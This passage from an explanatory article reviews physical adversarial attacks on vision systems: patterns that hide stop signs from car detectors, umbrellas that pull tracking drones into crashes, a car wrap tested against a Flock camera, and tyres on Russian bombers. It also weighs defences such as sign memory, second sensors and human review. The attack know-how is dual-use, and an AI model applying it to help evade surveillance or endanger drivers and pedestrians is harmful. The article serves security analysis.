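| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | 0.1% or less |

The success rate is the altered sign's miss rate averaged over nine stretches of road. In five of them, YOLOv2 never found the plain sign either. The plain sign's average miss rate was 66.4%, so the pattern added about 5 percentage points, and distance accounts for the rest of the misses. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

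Misses also have to happen far enough from the sign to affect braking. At 30 miles per hour, the simulated car needs about 15 metres to stop, so misses closer than that come too late to matter. Under one attack on YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker already had the sign when the car needed to brake.

Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute part of the failure to earlier researchers giving every sign size in pixels equal weight when computing their patterns. When a real car approaches a sign at constant speed, small sizes are much more common. A sign that is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres is 50 pixels wide at 20 metres and 25 at 40. The car travels 20 metres while the sign grows from 25 to 50 pixels, but only 10 metres while it grows from 50 to 100. The smaller sizes therefore fill twice as many frames as the larger ones, but equal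 weighting gives them half as much weight. In general, the number of frames at a width of *s* pixels is proportional to 1/*s*².

When Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks around realistic sizes and the distances that affect braking, the car ran the stop sign in 10% to 100% of runs, depending on the detector and speed. The average was about 72%, compared with zero for the original attacks under the same conditions. The rest of the driving system therefore protected the car much less against attacks designed to account for it than against the original ones.

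The original result of zero also depended on the car's settings. In another test at 35 miles per hour, with the car braking gently, one of the original attacks on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking rule and 50% with the rule from Autoware.AI, another driving system. It caused none when the car braked hard. Stopping from that speed takes about 36 metres with gentle braking and 20 with hard braking, so a car that brakes gently has to detect the sign from farther away, where it appears smaller. The comparison doesn't include a sign without the attack, so distance alone may explain some of these violations.

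Pedestrians were less well protected than stop signs. An earlier adversarial T-shirt led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs, averaged over three YOLO detectors and three speeds, and a redesigned one led to a collision in 82%. The results again lack a control with an ordinary shirt.

These were white-box attacks. The simulator deleted detections at random within each stretch of road, but real misses tend to come in runs. Longer runs would more often make the tracker lose a sign it already follows, so the simulation may understate the danger.

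### Sign recognition in cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving. A result from one car shows that such an attack is possible, but not how many other cars it would work on.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from popular brands, from model years 2023 or 2024. They computed three published hiding attacks on both YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six patterns. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, so there were 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. They did three drives for each combination. All the cars recognised the plain signs every time.

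The attack succeeded on every run in two of the 30 combinations and failed on every run in the other 28, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car. The original papers had reported transfer rates averaging 51.6%.

Published transfer rates did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars. Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, which had the lowest rate, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

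With only three runs per combination, the test can't rule out any particular combination, because three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%. The test is much better evidence that no attack works on most cars. The paper estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts every car that five brands sold, although the paper tested only one model from each of four of them.

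The researchers also found that three of the four cars store detected signs by location. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, removed it, waited a minute and drove the car past the spot. The car still treated the sign as present. An ordinary tracker would normally have dropped it within about three seconds.

This kind of memory makes hiding much harder, because one successful detection anywhere on the approach is enough. If the approach gives the car *m* separate chances to memorise the sign, and the attack succeeds at chance *i* with probability *fᵢ*, it hides the sign from the system with probability

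*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₘ*

An attack that always works on the far half of a car's approach to a sign and never on the near half has an average success rate of 50%, but the car still detects the sign on every approach. Memory of earlier detections makes it harder to hide a sign, but it helps an attack that makes the car see a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

Wang, Xie and colleagues filmed printed signs and recalculated the attacks' success rates in this way.

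| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' stickers, white-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, white-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, white-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| All three, transferred to six other detectors | 39.1% | 12.6% |

Multiplying the probabilities assumes independence, so the figures in the last column may be too low when an attack tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all.

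Memory doesn't explain which cars the attacks fooled, though. The one car without memory resisted all 18 attacked runs, while the car that failed on stop signs has it. Differences between the manufacturers' detectors probably matter at least as much. The slow test speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 miles per hour, a car has about 22 seconds to find the sign over the last 50 metres, compared with under 4 seconds at 30.

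### Drones that come too close

A tracker can also fail by keeping its target but getting the size wrong. Some drones follow a person by keeping the person's box the same size in the picture. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer, as it would if the person had moved away. If the box fell to half its proper height, a drone following at 12 metres would move in to 6.

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used printed umbrellas to exploit a weakness in three consumer drones. They tested each drone in ten flights, without access to its software.

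| Drone | Starting distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Came within 9 m in 60% of flights and within 6 m in 30%; no crashes |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | Crashed in 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | Crashed in 80% |

Only one of the printed patterns worked on these drones. Its average transfer score on other trackers in digital tests was 18.2%, so in this case a low laboratory score underestimated the effect on real products. Feedback may explain the difference, because each time a drone accepts a box that is too small, it moves closer and stays there unless something corrects it. In the traffic-sign test, a single detection could defeat the attack.

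The flights did not include a plain umbrella as a control, although the researchers confirmed on the DJI controller's screen that the box had shrunk onto the pattern. Their white-box tests had reported success rates of up to 100%, but these results are less convincing than they appear. An experimenter carried the drone forward by hand, and because the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, some runs met the 9-metre criterion before the attack began.

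The same study tested defences that check whether a tracked box behaves plausibly over time. PercepGuard flagged 60.7% of the original attacks but only 2.8% of attacks designed to evade it. VOGUES flagged 52.4% of such attacks but also 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, so an operator would probably switch it off.

These drone, driving and traffic-sign studies all come from Alfred Chen's group at the University of California, Irvine. Their tests are closer to tests of complete systems than most, but other groups have not yet confirmed the results.

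### The car wrap and the shirt

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2026, a security specialist named Swearingen presented noRecognition, a set of adversarial patterns for cars and clothing. TechSpot reported that he and the YouTube channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera, which logs passing vehicles. Swearingen told TechCrunch that they had "proved it was effective."

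According to Bitdefender, the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing. Swearingen said the wheels were a challenge and that his system needed 31 million attempts to find a working pattern. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* describes the project's own literature as light on technical detail. Donut Media had not yet released its video when TechSpot reported the test.

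A patterned wrap could plausibly hide a car from a deployed camera's software, since published patterns have hidden vehicles from detectors in simulators and cars from a real overhead camera. But one successful drive past a camera is weak evidence, because a pattern that works only 5% of the time could still succeed on that pass. To show with 95% confidence that the pattern works more than 95% of the time, the car would have to go unlogged on all of 59 independent passes. Testers would also have to drive the same car past unwrapped and in a plain wrap to measure how often the software misses an ordinary vehicle. The result would apply only to the camera, software version and conditions tested, and the manufacturer can change the software without telling anyone.

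A car missing from the log can still be identified because it remains in the footage. Schneier on Security's *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (2026) describes tracking by features other than the plate. A vivid, unusual wrap could make a car easier to find in the recordings.

The artist Simon Weckert demonstrated his patterned shirt on a generic, open-source version of YOLO. He states that he makes no claim about any government system and does not promise anonymity. Part of his point is that nobody can check such a claim in Berlin, because the supplier of the city's surveillance system is secret.

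A Gizmodo reporter repeated the result with a similar detector that runs in a web browser. The detector boxed people far in the background but not the man in the shirt at the front, so it was working on that image, and distance can't explain the miss. This test independently supports the effect on YOLO-like detectors, but it provides no evidence about police cameras, which may run a different model and track people over many frames.

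### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid over their wings and fuselages. This is the best-known possible case of concealment from automated image analysis, and it did not require a computed pattern.

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that when Russia puts tyres on a warplane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes her and treats the remark as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare a target with stored images. The date of her remark comes from The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024).

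Her quoted words describe an effect on computer vision models, without measurements, and don't establish why Russia used the tyres. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* notes that Russia has not explained them. Aussiedlerbote reports that a NATO official had earlier told CNN the alliance suspected the tyres were a defence against drones, and adds that it was uncertain whether they had any effect. The missile explanation is still an inference, though a reasonable one. The War Zone drew a similar inference about the new paint on ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

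The effect on vision models is believable, since pasting plain random noise on aircraft roughly halved YOLOv2's average precision in Adhikari and colleagues' tests on overhead images. But the missiles that The War Zone discusses use infrared images, so a result from ordinary photographs may not apply to them. None of these accounts documents a weapon or an image-analysis system that missed a bomber because of the tyres.

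Moore was mainly concerned with how quickly an operator can respond. Analysts can label pictures of aircraft covered with tyres and retrain the model, but if this takes six months, the other side can cover its aircraft with something else the next day.

### Other sensors and human review

A second sensor helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a pattern makes a camera miss 90% of people, while a thermal sensor, which the pattern doesn't affect, misses 20%. If the misses are independent and the system reports a person whenever either sensor finds one, it misses 18%. If the system requires both sensors to agree, which reduces false alarms, it misses 92%, slightly more than the camera would alone.

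Distance and cover often affect several sensors at once. A parked car blocks a thermal sensor's view as well as an ordinary camera's, so the two would miss many of the same people. An attacker may also target more than one sensor at once. Xie, Fakih and colleagues cite *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR*, a 2021 study of physical attacks on driving systems that combine sensors (lidar measures distance with laser light).

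Human review usually comes after the software raises an alert. In one weapon-detection product, an operator checks the footage when the software reports a weapon, according to the vendor's account in IO+'s *How AI powers efficient weapon detection tools*. In Mannheim's police video project, the police likewise decide, according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI-powered surveillance*.

A reviewer who sees only the software's alerts can correct false alarms but not misses. If the software flags 40% of evaders and the reviewer confirms 95% of those alerts, the system catches 38% of evaders. Review can still help indirectly, because the operator can set a lower confidence threshold when someone is there to reject the extra false alarms.

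A guard watching the video might notice a strange pattern, but in an online survey of 200 people for the *FlyTrap* study, only 5.9% picked out the adversarial umbrella as suspicious. Guards might respond differently from people taking a survey, but they can't watch every camera all the time.

To find out how many people the software misses, an operator needs someone to check footage that produced no alert. A random sample can reveal ordinary misses, such as distant people or people behind cars. Deliberate evaders may be too rare to appear in the sample, so the operator would also have to send volunteers past the cameras and count how many the complete system reports.
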